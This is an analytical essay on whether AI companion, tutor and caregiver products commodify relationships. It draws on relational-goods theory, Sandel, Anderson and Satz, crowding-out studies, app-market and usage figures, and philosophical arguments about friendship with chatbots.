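# AI companions, tutors and caregivers and the commodification of relationships

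## What is being sold, and what makes a good relational

An AI companion is a product designed for ongoing, emotionally involved conversation with one user, usually through a named character with a face, a voice and a stored record of earlier exchanges. Companies also sell AI tutors, which teach through conversation, and AI caregivers, which are apps and devices that talk with, remind and monitor people who need help, many of them old. They charge by subscription or by message, or earn money from advertisements. People have mostly got conversation, comfort, teaching and care from one another, sometimes for money but often not, and these products have revived an old argument about whether selling some goods changes them. One camp holds that selling companionship spoils it. Another replies that companies selling chatbots aren't selling relationships, so the sale spoils nothing. Others point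 out that nurses and teachers are paid and still care about the people they help. Some critics don't object to the sale itself but worry about lonely customers buying from companies that know a great deal about them.

Replika is a companion app that the company Luka launched in 2017. The basic app is free. According to Luka's help pages, Pro subscribers can also set their relationship status to "Romantic Partner," see unblurred messages and photos, exchange voice messages, make calls and choose from premium voices. In April 2026, Replika's listing in the Canadian App Store included monthly prices of C$10.49 and C$18.99, annual plans from C$62.99 to C$114.99, a Platinum tier at C$123.99, and packs of "gems," an in-app currency, from C$0.99 to C$19.99.

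Most of that resembles any software upgrade, but the relationship status is different. A person becomes someone's romantic partner only by agreeing to it, and that agreement is a large part of what "romantic partner" means. A Replika subscriber gets a character that answers as a partner might for as long as the payments continue, and no second person has to consent. The subscriber has certainly bought some functions. Whether they have also bought part of what a partner gives depends on what kind of good that is. Scholars had a name for that kind of good long before chatbots.

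### Relational goods

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the sociologist Pierpaolo Donati each published a version of the idea of a relational good in 1986, followed by the economist Benedetto Gui in 1987 and the political scientist Carole Uhlaner in 1989. *Relational Goods*, by the Italian economist Luigino Bruni, compares their definitions, which differ somewhat. Gui treated every meeting between people, which he called an "encounter," as a small process of production. A doctor and a patient get through their business and may also produce warmth or recognition, and that extra output is the relational good. Friendship, for Gui, is a long series of encounters in which the relational good is one ingredient. For Nussbaum, the relationship itself is the good, so friendship, mutual love and civic engagement begin and end with the tie between the people in them. Donati stressed that relational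 goods arise out of the relationship and can change what the people in it want, so neither person simply chooses them. For Uhlaner, a relational good exists only once a person and some "non-arbitrary others" have acted together and agree that it exists.

The difference between Gui's and Nussbaum's definitions matters for the Replika subscriber. If relational goods are by-products of encounters, as Gui holds, a paid hour can include one without the payment necessarily affecting it. Nussbaum treats the relationship itself as the good, so a seller would have to sell the relationship. Both definitions still describe a good, such as friendship, that exists only between particular people who produce and enjoy it together.

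Bruni draws seven characteristics of relational goods from this literature. The three most important are identity, reciprocity and simultaneity, which Uhlaner (2015) also identifies as key in *Relational Goods and Overcoming Barriers to Collective Action*.

Identity means that it matters who the other person is. When a friend of forty years moves away, an equally amusing new neighbor does not replace the friendship. A pupil may work hard for the teacher who remembers how badly last year went, and coast for a substitute with the same lesson plan. A man with dementia may let one aide wash him and fight off another who is just as well trained. Uhlaner's 1989 formulation excludes any exchange in which anyone could anonymously supply either side. It is less clear how specific the other person has to be. Uhlaner acknowledges this in *Relational Goods and Resolving the Paradox of Political Participation*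 (2014), calling identity "slippery yet crucial." People in a theater, for example, can enjoy sharing the evening with strangers they recognize as somehow like themselves.

Reciprocity means that each party can enjoy the good only if the other takes part in it too. Nussbaum takes this idea from Aristotle, who doubted that anything worth calling love or friendship remained without mutual activity, feeling and awareness. A fan may adore a singer who has never heard of him, but that does not make them friends. The exchange can be uneven. A nurse does far more for a patient than the patient does in return, but the patient's joke at six in the morning is still a contribution. Similarly, a child who finally gets long division right can see that the teacher is pleased.

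Simultaneity means that people produce and consume a relational good in the same act, whereas a factory finishes a shoe before anyone wears it. A tutor has to respond to a student's confusion as it happens, so this part of teaching can't be recorded in advance like a lecture. An agency can leave a hot meal at an old woman's door, but someone has to be there at mealtime to eat it with her. Nobody can therefore free-ride on a relational good. In Bruni's example of a trip among friends, someone who makes no effort with the others still gets the trip, which is an ordinary market good, but misses the companionship.

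A Replika subscription meets some of these tests better than others. The subscriber may well care about this particular character and its history, and refuse to exchange it for a new one. The replies also arrive while the subscriber is there to read them. Reciprocity is harder to meet because it requires someone on the other side who takes part. Uhlaner's 2014 paper argues that no outside observer can determine how much non-anonymity is enough, because that depends on the subjective experience of each actor. This gives the subscriber some support, although the argument assumes there are two actors.

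### Neither private nor public

Economists commonly sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. By both tests, a sandwich is a private good and clean air is a public one. Club goods fall in between. The club can turn people away, but a member does not care who the other members are. Relational goods fit none of these categories because all of them leave out the relationship. Bruni gives the example of museum visitors admiring the same painting, each consuming a public good in isolation from the others. Uhlaner's example is a sunset, a public good that a person can enjoy alone. The extra enjoyment of watching it with a friend is a relational good.

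To put her definition in symbols, let r_A and r_B stand for how much two friends, A and B, take part in an evening together. A's utility rises with both r_A and r_B, and so does B's. If r_B is zero, A gets none of the good, however much A takes part. A's benefit from clean air, by contrast, depends on how much of it there is, not on whether B is breathing it.

As software, the Replika subscription looks like a club good, because Luka can exclude people who do not pay and subscribers have no stake in who the other subscribers are. There is nothing wrong with selling software this way, but there is a dispute over whether the subscription also includes something else.

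### Two senses of commodification

Bruni's remaining characteristics are that the people involved must want the relationship for itself and not as a means to something else; that the good must emerge between them, often without either having planned it; and that it must have a value but no market price, which makes it a good and not, in Marx's vocabulary, a commodity. Bruni does not apply the price condition strictly. If he did, it would settle the whole argument by definition, because a relational good with a price would no longer count as one. He writes that a relational good can emerge in the middle of a normal market transaction, and gives the example of a business meeting that stops when one participant gets a call from home, after which the people at the table start talking about their children. Uhlaner similarly accepts that a friend may later be useful for getting a job interview,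 so long as nobody pursued the friendship for that. On this looser reading, the part without a price is whatever the parties could not have put in the contract.

Commodification can mean buying and selling something, or it can mean that people come to treat and value it as a thing to be bought and sold, replaceable by anything of equal worth. The two often happen together.

People can pay for a relationship without treating it as merchandise. A family pays a piano teacher by the hour, but if an equally skilled teacher opened a cheaper studio next door, neither the child nor the current teacher need regard those lessons as the same thing at a lower price. People can also treat something as merchandise when it isn't for sale, such as prayer. Bruni warns that economists who value an hour of prayer at the wages a person gives up by praying will have to conclude that an executive's prayer is worth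 a thousand times as much as a housewife's.

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps and found that Replika, Linky and Paradot each track the user's relationship with a character in levels, with higher levels unlocking features such as more "intimacy." Even a user who never spends money could learn from this to think of closeness as something to accumulate and redeem. The study examined the apps' screens and not their users, so it doesn't show whether users do learn this.

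Objections to the two senses of commodification need different replies. Making a companion free would answer an objection to the price but not one to the attitude. A legislature can also permit the sale of a good while protecting its noncommercial aspects, an arrangement the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin named incomplete commodification.

### Companions, tutors and caregivers

Companions, tutors and care devices differ in why people use them and who pays. People use a companion app for company and a tutor to learn a subject such as algebra. Someone may have a care device at home because they or a relative want them to remember their pills. In Gui's terms, tutoring and care have an official output and anything relational is extra, while a companion has no other output. Users usually pay for a companion themselves, but a school may pay for a tutor, and a family or public agency for a care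 device.

In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) counted an app as a companion, rather than a general assistant, if it offered a social character with a continuing identity, allowed open-ended conversation and generated its replies with an AI model. ChatGPT and Claude don't qualify because, in the researchers' view, they have names but no persistent social identity. The researchers then separated apps by purpose. A "mafia boyfriend" is relational, a "tattoo designer" is a task-focused assistant presented as a character, and an "astronomer boyfriend" is a hybrid. When they selected apps for the study, Grok met the definition on Apple phones, where it had a "companions" feature, but not on Android.

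Defining AI companions by what they were designed for leaves out people who use a general assistant as a companion, as Brigham and colleagues acknowledge some do. We should therefore distinguish people who use apps sold as company from people who find company in an assistant sold for work and answering questions.

### Metering

Metering means charging for a relationship-like service by unit or tier, whether per month, per message, per feature or per advertisement seen. Rauh and colleagues opened accounts on Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription on each, and recorded what changed after each purchase. The currency buys things like items for the character or more and better generated content. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat. In Paradot, one researcher saw a notice that memories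 were forming, clicked to view them, and was taken to a pitch for the paid tier. Rauh and colleagues class much of this as manipulative design.

Character.AI lets users chat with a large catalog of characters and charges for different things than Replika does. According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, a piece of investor research, the core chat is free, and the c.ai+ subscription, at $9.99 a month, mostly makes it more convenient, with faster replies, priority access and voice. Replika charges earlier, in return for relationship modes and roleplay. This difference seems more important than the dollar or two between the prices, because Replika Pro customers are paying for a different kind of conversation, while c.ai+ customers are mostly paying for quicker access to one that anyone can have.

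Companies sell general assistants in tiers, without mentioning relationships. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* describes a plan billed only monthly and a higher tier, Pro, that may include higher usage limits. A user who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce pays under the same plans as one who writes code with it.

*Buyers lose age ratings on 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps* (2026), from the trade publication PPC Land, reports that advertisements support the free tiers of companion apps and that well under 5% of users subscribe. It also describes firms that place advertisements inside companion conversations and match them to what the user is discussing. For consumer AI as a whole, however, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), a ranking from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attributes essentially all revenue to subscriptions and usage charges. Both can be true,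 since many free users may see advertisements that bring in very little. Moore's ranking also excludes products designed mainly for sexual use, so it omits part of the companion market.

### The size of the market

The most widely repeated count of companion apps is 337 active in July 2025, from the analytics firm Appfigures. Appetizer Mobile's *AI companion apps bring in $120M in 2025* (2025) adds that Appfigures counted only apps that were earning revenue, a detail that is often omitted. Later counts are higher, but they count different things.

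| Date | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | Active companion apps | Rauh and colleagues |
| 2024 | 86 | Active companion apps | Rauh and colleagues |
| July 2025 | 337 | Active apps earning revenue | Appetizer Mobile |
| October 2025 | 489 | Distinct apps advertising relational or hybrid companions, from three search terms in two stores | Brigham and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 4,346 | Store listings for AI character and companion apps, earning or not | PPC Land |

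The bottom row is not evidence of thirteenfold growth in a year. Its 4,346 listings include 306 apps that appear in both stores, which leaves 4,040 distinct apps, most with relatively few downloads. On Google Play, 86% of the listings have 100,000 downloads or fewer, while the top ten account for about 44% of all downloads. Brigham's 489 understates the market because the search tool returned at most 249 results per term. The market has certainly grown since 2022, but how fast it has grown since mid-2025 is unknown.

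Dedicated companion apps earn a small share of what people spend on AI apps. Appfigures put their revenue at $82 million for the first half of 2025. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) expected AI apps of all kinds to take more than $4 billion in in-app purchases in the first half of 2026. The companion figure is about 2% of that, though it is a year older. According to the same report, ChatGPT's mobile app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026. Luka claims on Replika's website that the app has more than 42 million users, but does not say how many are still active.

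The best recent data on users, rather than apps, come from the United States. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4%, or roughly ten million people, said they use them for companionship. Emotional support is more common among young adults, with one in five of those under 30 reporting it, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Other surveys have found far higher figures. Rauh and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey, which they describe as globally representative, in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. Use could not have fallen from 70.5% to 10% in eight months, so the samples or the questions must differ. Pew's figures are the safer guide for the United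 States.

Far fewer people pay for AI chatbots than use them. By Moore's figures, 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, for any purpose, as of August 2026. Pew asked about AI chatbots in general, so its figure of ten million may include people who confide in a general assistant and have never installed a companion app.

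## The view that selling companionship spoils it

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that a sale can damage a good even when both buyer and seller are satisfied. In an essay for Boston Review, he begins with a person who wants more friends and considers buying some. Much of what friends do is for sale, but buying it doesn't get the person a friend. People can hire someone to collect their mail or mind their children, and a therapist to listen to their troubles. For a while, a website rented out good-looking "friends" to decorate Facebook pages for $0.99 a month each. Sandel writes that the money that buys the friendship "dissolves it, or turns it into something else."

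A well-matched kidney works equally well whether it was bought or donated, so people who object to selling kidneys can't say, as they might about friendship, that the sale ruins the kidney. Friends seem to be something money can't buy, and kidneys something it can buy but perhaps shouldn't. Sandel argues that these two categories are connected, using cases that fall between them.

One of Sandel's examples is the wedding toast. When he wrote, a best man could fill in an online questionnaire, pay $149 and receive a custom speech within three business days. Suppose the speech moves the groom to tears, and he later learns that it was bought. The toast did what toasts are supposed to do, but most people in his place would think less of it. Sandel suspects that a bought toast may work only because the audience doesn't know.

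Presents are another case. The economist Joel Waldfogel estimated that holiday presents are worth about 20% less to the people who receive them than the same amount in cash, because givers choose badly. Gregory Mankiw, also an economist, explains the custom as a signal. A man knows whether he loves his girlfriend, she would like to know too, and he can show her by choosing a present well. Sandel replies that if love were a piece of private information, cash would convey it just as well, and more cash would convey more love. He thinks choosing a present carefully is itself a way of being attentive to someone.

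In Sandel's account, friendship consists partly of norms such as sympathy, generosity and thoughtfulness. Someone who befriends you for a wage has replaced all of these with a different reason for being there. A best man who buys his speech may be a devoted friend who can't write well, in which case the toast loses only some of the thoughtfulness it would normally express. Markets can therefore damage goods without destroying them, and Sandel concludes that people can't decide where markets belong until they decide how to value the goods being sold.

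AI companions don't fit either example very well. A Replika subscriber has not turned a friend into an employee, because there was no friend before the first payment. Unlike the groom, she knows she is paying for software that writes the messages. The toast is closer to a letter of condolence that someone has ChatGPT write and then signs. To apply Sandel's argument to companions, a critic needs evidence that people who buy attention will come to value attention differently, including the attention they get from other people.

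### Corruption and fairness

Sandel separates this corruption objection from an objection about fairness. A peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family may not have freely agreed to the sale, and a society could address that objection by making sure nobody was so poor. The corruption objection would remain, because it also applies to sales between equals.

Sandel (2013) shows the difference between unfairness and corruption with companies that charge lobbyists $50 an hour to have someone, often a homeless person, stand in line for a seat at a congressional hearing. This is unfair to ordinary citizens, who can't afford it. The government could address the unfairness by taxing the lobbyists and giving everyone else vouchers for line-standing. Sandel would still object, because he thinks that access to Congress belongs to people as citizens and that selling it degrades it. He defines corrupting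 a good as valuing it in a lower way than it deserves.

Suppose a health service gave every lonely person a voucher for the top tier of a companion app. Poorer users would no longer have to sit through advertisements or see blurred photos. Anyone who thought people shouldn't get their company from a product would object just as much as before, and perhaps more, since the government would now be paying for it. Someone else might hold only the fairness objection, thinking companions wholesome but not wanting a firm to charge a grieving widower by the message.

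Sandel does not think corruption always justifies a ban. He discusses a proposal to let countries pay one another to take in refugees, which he thinks would teach people to see refugees as burdens or as revenue. He accepts that someone could agree and still conclude that the scheme does more good than harm.

### Anderson's five market norms

Sandel takes the idea of higher and lower modes of valuation from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. In *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, Anderson (1990) sets out to explain how economic goods differ from other goods. In her theory, market norms properly govern a good if people can get its full value by using it. She lists five such norms: market dealings are impersonal, egoistic, exclusive, want-regarding and oriented to exit rather than voice. Badhwar (2008), a critic of Anderson, gives the example in *Friendship and commercial societies* of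 paying a street vendor two dollars for a hot dog. All five norms describe that purchase, but they apply less evenly to companions, tutors and caregivers.

**Impersonal.** Badhwar and the vendor neither know nor care about each other's character. Luka's dealings with its subscribers are similarly impersonal, since it offers everyone the same plans. The app's conversations with a subscriber are more personal, because it has a record of what she said about her sister, and she may be attached to this character and no other. Tutoring is hard to do impersonally, because explaining fractions to a child means finding out where that child went wrong. An AI tutor that keeps track of mistakes could do this without any person knowing the child. Whether care can be impersonal depends on the task. A pill reminder can be, but few people would want to be washed impersonally.

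The vendor and his customer are **egoistic** in that each looks after his own interests, and so are Luka and a subscriber. With tutors and care devices, egoism describes the sellers better than the buyers, who are often acting for someone else, such as a child who needs help with algebra or an elderly parent.

An **exclusive** good benefits only the person who has it. When Badhwar buys a hot dog for two dollars, the vendor gets the money and Badhwar gets the hot dog, and neither shares in what the other got. Friends, according to Anderson, produce and enjoy goods such as trust and companionship together. A companion subscription is like the hot dog sale, since the company gets the money and the subscriber gets the comfort. Tutoring and care also benefit people other than the recipient. A whole class gains when the slowest reader catches up, and a daughter sleeps better when somebody is with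 her father.

**Want-regarding.** The vendor doesn't ask whether a hot dog is good for his customer. A tutor who did the same would be a bad one, because a pupil with homework due in the morning wants the answer but needs to learn the method. A caregiver can't go by wants alone either if the patient wants to skip his heart pills. Companions are harder to judge. Someone rehearsing a difficult conversation may be well served by a character that plays along. But friends also tell each other to go to bed or to apologize, and a seller that attends only to wants has no reason to build a companion that gives such advice, though it might if users stayed longer with a companion whose advice was sometimes unwelcome.

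The economist Albert Hirschman said unhappy customers can leave, which he called **exit**, or stay and argue, which he called **voice**. A user can argue with her AI companion, but her main power over the company is to cancel. Friends who fall out usually try arguing before they end the friendship. Anderson thinks voice should govern schools because they train future citizens, according to *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College course handout. On that view, parents who dislike their school's AI tutor should have some say over it, beyond the right to move their child. People who need care may struggle to use either exit or voice. A woman with dementia can't shop around for a better device, and the company may never hear her complaints, so someone else has to choose and complain for her.

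For companions, then, the norms fit the contract with the company much better than they fit the conversation. This leaves Anderson's followers with a narrower but serious worry that the company, which also designs the character, may design it to suit the contract. The Pomona handout includes a human parallel from Anderson, in which professionals at for-profit firms face pressure to give unnecessary procedures to people who can pay and inferior care to people who can't.

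Badhwar has a more basic objection, that the five norms describe brief dealings between strangers, whether or not money changes hands. Two club members who meet for a single game of squash are using each other for exercise, and any equally good player would do. If they keep playing, they may come to like each other and miss each other's company. The same thing happens between shopkeepers and their regulars. Badhwar concedes one lasting difference, that a business relationship, as business, has to be mainly a means to something else.

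This is a good argument about vendors, tutors and home aides, but it doesn't transfer easily to companion apps. In Badhwar's examples, dealings become less impersonal because two people get to know each other. A person can subscribe to Replika for five years without anyone at Luka getting to know her. She may grow much more attached in that time, while the company's side of the relationship hardly changes.

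### Evidence that money weakens other motives

Sandel also relies on evidence for crowding out, in which an offer of money weakens a moral or affectionate motive. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a possible site for a nuclear waste repository. When asked whether they would vote to accept the repository if parliament decided to build it there, 51% said yes. When the economists added a yearly payment to each resident, support fell to 25%. Raising the offer to as much as $8,700 a person did not restore support. Of the people who rejected the money, 83% explained that they could not be bribed.

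The fall is hard to explain if money only ever adds a reason to say yes. But the survey covered one village and asked about a hypothetical payment. Some residents may have refused the money in front of an interviewer but felt differently about a real check.

A more recent randomized choice experiment points the other way. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found that people accept nuclear power less readily when they might get a waste repository nearby. The researchers interpret part of this as free riding, since these people want the electricity without living near the waste. Economic incentives reduced the free riding. Unlike the Swiss survey, the experiment measured support for nuclear power as well as willingness to live near the waste, so the two aren't directly comparable. But it counts against a general rule that paying people to accept a burden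 backfires.

The day-care study looked at actual behavior. Parents at day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, often arrived late to pick up their children, so a teacher had to stay behind. In *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, the political philosopher Debra Satz (2019) describes how six centers began to fine latecomers. Lateness doubled, and when the centers dropped the fine three months later, parents kept arriving late. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into something they could buy. Sandel points out that if the centers had only wanted to cover the cost of staying open, the policy might have counted as a success.

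The sociologist Richard Titmuss made the broadest claim in *The Gift Relationship* (1970), where he compared Britain, where all blood for transfusion came from unpaid donors, with the United States, where commercial blood banks bought some of it, typically from poor people. He argued that the American system had more shortages, more waste, higher costs and a greater risk of contaminated blood, and that the market also discouraged people from giving. According to CounterPunch's *What the Market Does to Our Souls* (2012), he found that voluntary donations fell in absolute terms in the United States and Japan, while in England and Wales supply rose more than demand.

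The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted Titmuss's claims about the quality of blood but not those about the quantity. He argued that a country that relies on donors only adds an option when it also allows sales, since anyone who likes giving can still give. Titmuss's answer was that the option to sell changes the gift. In Satz's paraphrase, a donor who used to give life now gives the equivalent of fifty dollars. Satz thinks Arrow was wrong and that numerous later studies support Titmuss about motives. Titmuss's own evidence is weaker than her verdict might suggest, because countries differ in many ways besides how they collect blood. Satz adds that crowding out isn't inevitable, and that nobody can know in advance whether a given payment will increase or reduce the behavior it is meant to encourage.

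### From donors to chatbots

The villagers and the blood donors had a motive for giving before anyone mentioned money. An AI companion was not keeping its users company out of affection before Luka introduced a subscription, so the subscription had no unpaid affection to crowd out. The Swiss survey and Titmuss's figures are therefore irrelevant to what happens to the companion.

We might still learn something from them about the people around it. The Haifa parents are the most useful comparison because they were the ones who paid and whose attitude changed. Once they had paid for the teacher's time, they seem to have stopped feeling that they were imposing on her. A companion user never imposes on anyone, even at three in the morning. She may get used to company that makes no demands and start to find her friends demanding. Apps that make "intimacy" a reward for reaching a higher level might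 encourage this.

Whether attitudes spread like this is an open question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013), the whole objection depends on whether people can keep a market attitude within the economic part of their lives. Badhwar doubts that it spreads as easily as Anderson fears, and asks whether people who could legally buy marijuana would stop valuing anything else. Satz cites an experiment by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames that might suggest it spreads somewhat. They gave people money to divide between a private account and a public one, then multiplied the money in the public account and shared it out equally. Across eleven versions, people put an average of about 49% into the public account, while first-year graduate students in economics put in 20%. Studying markets may have made the students less generous, but they hadn't been studying economics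 at graduate level for long. It's at least as likely that less generous people choose to study economics, or that the students had worked out the most profitable strategy.

Friends and relatives may change too, even though nobody pays them. Titmuss thought the mere existence of a market discouraged people who had no intention of selling. A son who visits his mother every Sunday may visit less once she has a device that talks to her. He might reason that she is no longer alone, or he might feel that his afternoon with her now provides only what a monthly subscription could. The first reason is ordinary substitution, which would happen even if the device were free. Only the second is crowding out in Titmuss's sense. The comparison that best fits the case against companions comes from the study with the weakest design.

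Arrow and Sandel would disagree about whether the son's absence matters for his character. Arrow regarded altruism as a scarce resource that society should not use up recklessly. If he was right, a companion that handles the ordinary evenings leaves friends and family with more patience for the bad ones. Sandel thinks love and generosity grow with practice, and that a couple who asked little of each other to save their love for emergencies would end up with less of it. Satz similarly worries that markets in general can wear away the skills of compromise and restraint by offering easy substitutes for them. Sandel's view seems closer to how people learn to look after one another, at least when they aren't already exhausted, as a daughter might be after four nights up with her father.

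To test whether paying for companionship changes the buyer, researchers would have to separate the effect of paying from the effect of using the product. They could give new users the same companion and randomly assign them to a subscription, a charge per message, advertisements or free access. They could then ask how users describe the character and, more importantly, measure how patient they are with a friend who is late or dull. Dropping the charges after three months would show whether any change lasts after people stop paying, as it did in Haifa. Comparing existing subscribers with free users wouldn't isolate the effect of paying, because people who choose to pay were probably more attached to begin with.

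### Satz's reply

Satz agrees with Sandel that markets shape people as well as distribute goods, but she argues in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that friendship is one of only a few goods that selling destroys. She thinks we can infer little about how people value most goods from the fact that they buy and sell them. A believer can buy a Bible without thinking that its price measures its worth, and a paid caregiver can love the children she looks after. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Satz gives only friendship, love and Nobel Prizes as examples of goods whose meaning is incompatible with selling them. She also notes that people disagree about what many goods mean, so an appeal to the meaning of health care, for instance, won't persuade anyone who understands it differently.

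The exception she concedes gives critics of companion apps less support than they might hope, even though the apps advertise friendship and love. If a sale destroys friendship, no company can sell it, and a law against selling it would have nothing to forbid. Whatever Replika subscribers pay for must be something that a sale doesn't destroy. Critics can still say that it is a poor imitation of friendship or that it harms subscribers, but those objections are different from the one about hired friends.

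Satz doesn't want to forbid a sale merely because it degrades the good being sold. She would allow bought toasts and cash presents, however tasteless, because a liberal society gives people "the right to be crude." By the same reasoning, an adult who pays for a flattering virtual boyfriend may be making a sad choice that the state has no reason to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by the philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who think that a sale's symbolism depends on culture and isn't enough by itself to condemn a market.

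Satz prefers to decide which markets to limit by looking at their effects. If the supply of a good is fixed, there may be reason to distribute it without a market. If a market would greatly increase the supply of something people need, there is a strong initial case for allowing it. Friends have limited time for each other, while software can provide almost unlimited companionship. On her test, the case for permitting companion apps is strong if they give company to people who would otherwise have none, and much weaker if they mostly replace company that people already had.

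Sandel could accept nearly all of this. He gives a reason to count a loss that economists tend to leave out, and he allows that other considerations may outweigh it. But his argument doesn't show how large the loss is, and the crowding-out studies can't show this for AI companions. Satz thinks that inequality usually explains people's unease about a market better than corruption does. Her example is a chain of kidney transplants linking 60 people, in which patients' relatives and friends traded organs without money. People who would be appalled by a kidney market tend not to mind the chain, although kidneys change hands in both. She thinks this is because being rich doesn't help anyone in the chain get a kidney.

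## The view that no relationship is being sold

If a sale destroys friendship, as Satz accepts, companion apps must be selling something else. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion by looking at AI systems instead of markets. Combined with the definition of a relational good, their argument goes like this:

1. A relational good, such as friendship, exists only between parties who each give something and receive something.
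2. An AI companion neither gives nor receives in that sense.
3. So a user and an AI companion produce no relational good, however long they talk.
4. A company can't sell a good that doesn't exist. It sells a substitute for friendship, or an imitation of it, and friendship itself has not been commodified.

The opening premise follows from the definition of a relational good, so the dispute is mostly about whether an AI companion can give or receive. The conclusion is also only that no relationship is bought or sold. People who spend their evenings with an imitation of a friend could still come to think of real friends as replaceable.

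If the argument holds, critics can't object that companion apps sell relationships, but they can still object that companies deceive users or that the imitation displaces human company. Similarly, a shop that sells silk roses wrongs its customers if it tells them the flowers are real, and the town may be worse off if everyone stops gardening. Honest labeling would deal with the deception but might not prevent the displacement, since a user who knows her companion is software may still stop calling her sister.

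Sellers may find this argument hard to use. Replika's motto begins "The AI companion who cares," according to Religion Unplugged's *AI Companions Can Give Support, But Distort What A Relationship Really Is*. If Luka, the company that makes Replika, claimed to sell software and not a relationship, it would have trouble defending that motto.

### Limited time and particular people

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, Symons and Sanwoolu imagine that AI companions end loneliness, public health improves and people prefer the companions to human company. They think something would still be missing. They discuss the film *Her*, in which Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system. He becomes more confident and less anxious, then learns that Samantha is talking to thousands of other people at the same time.

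People have limited time, so an evening spent with one friend can't be spent with anyone else. Symons and Sanwoolu think this sacrifice is part of what makes a friend's attention precious, and Samantha doesn't make it. In the Religion Unplugged article, Sanwoolu says more bluntly that an AI companion's attention "costs nothing, forecloses nothing" and therefore means nothing.

Symons and Sanwoolu compare the AI system with a man who fakes love for his own ends. The man is lying, but he spends his own limited time on the lie and could always come to mean it. The AI system isn't lying, because it has no hidden motive to misrepresent. A user who believes she is in a close relationship with it is mistaken. The philosophers set aside the separate question of whether its designers deceived her.

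The argument probably can't rest entirely on the claim that a companion gives up nothing by attending to a user. Many religious people believe that God loves each person without loving anyone else less, and they don't consider that love worthless. Engineers could also make a companion's attention scarce. Symons and Sanwoolu consider a companion that can manage only a few deep relationships, runs out of emotional energy, forgets minor events or has a fixed lifespan. Companies that charge by message already ration attention in a way, though users can lift the limit by paying more, which they can't do with a busy friend.

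Symons and Sanwoolu agree that built-in limits wouldn't be enough, because close relationships also involve obligations to one particular person. If a girl forgets her lunch, her mother may bring her food without feeding every other hungry child at the school. If the mother divided the lunch equally among them, her daughter could reasonably feel neglected. Part of being a parent is owing your child this kind of favoritism. The obligation comes from raising the child, so adoptive parents have it too.

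They then imagine Parentbot, an AI system that acts as a parent to a very large number of children. It could remember every child's fears and preferences, which no human father of a thousand could do. But each copy treats its own child as the favorite, and sometimes two of the children will want the same thing. Human parents have this problem with siblings, but they can favor both siblings over strangers, which Parentbot can't do if everyone is its child. The example is less troubling if each child has a separate system that acts only for that child, much as opposing parties in a lawsuit have separate lawyers.

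Symons and Sanwoolu's last argument is that an AI model must weigh loyalty and fairness on one scale because developers train it to improve a single numerical score, whereas a person can decide which kind of value matters more. This is their weakest argument, because a single score in training doesn't imply that the trained model compares everything on a single scale when it answers. Natural selection also favors one thing, reproductive success, yet it produced people who agonize over choices such as the paper's example of whether to skip feeding a friend's cat to see a comedian.

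### Being a friend to a chatbot

Symons and Sanwoolu mostly deny that an AI companion can give what a friend gives. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) agree that software doesn't love its users, but their main argument in *With Friends Like These* is that users can't be friends to the software either. Friends care about each other for each other's sake, know and welcome this, and share some of their lives. A person can sensibly care about something for its own sake only if it has a good of its own, meaning needs and interests that don't depend on anyone else's purposes.

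Lott and Hasselberger explain this by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, just as cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car is in good condition when it does what people want from cars, while a camel would need food and water even if nobody had ever wanted to ride one. A collector may love a car for its lines or its history, but someone who said he polished it for the car's own sake would be hard to understand. Lott and Hasselberger put chatbots in the same category as cars.

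To the objection that users love the character and not the code, Lott and Hasselberger answer with an imaginary program called Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practice responding with compassion. A virus that made the character cheerful would break the program. They conclude that the character is a tool too, since human purposes determine even whether it should be happy. When Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika in 2023, many users were distressed, but they observe that most users seemed to miss what the character had provided, and only a few suggested that the character was suffering.

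People value being able to drive a friend to the hospital or talk him out of a terrible decision. On this account, a user can say kind things to a companion but can't make its life go better, a loss that a survey of users' comfort could easily miss. Lott and Hasselberger think that friendships also strengthen patience and generosity by requiring them, and that a companion with no needs can't require either.

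A thing can have a good of its own even if somebody made it for a purpose. Breeders produce guide dogs to serve people, but what is good for a guide dog doesn't depend on how useful the dog is. Lott and Hasselberger accept this about animals because animals are living beings. They leave open whether anything that isn't alive could have a good of its own.

### Three defenses of AI friendship

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher starts from Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness, friendships based on pleasure, and deeper friendships in which friends value each other's character. He thinks robots can fairly easily be useful or pleasant friends, and that such friendships could supplement the deeper ones between people. He also argues that robots could be friends of the deeper kind. Nobody can inspect a human friend's inner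 life, so people judge their friends by behaviour, and Danaher sees no good reason to hold a robot that consistently behaves like a friend to a stricter standard.

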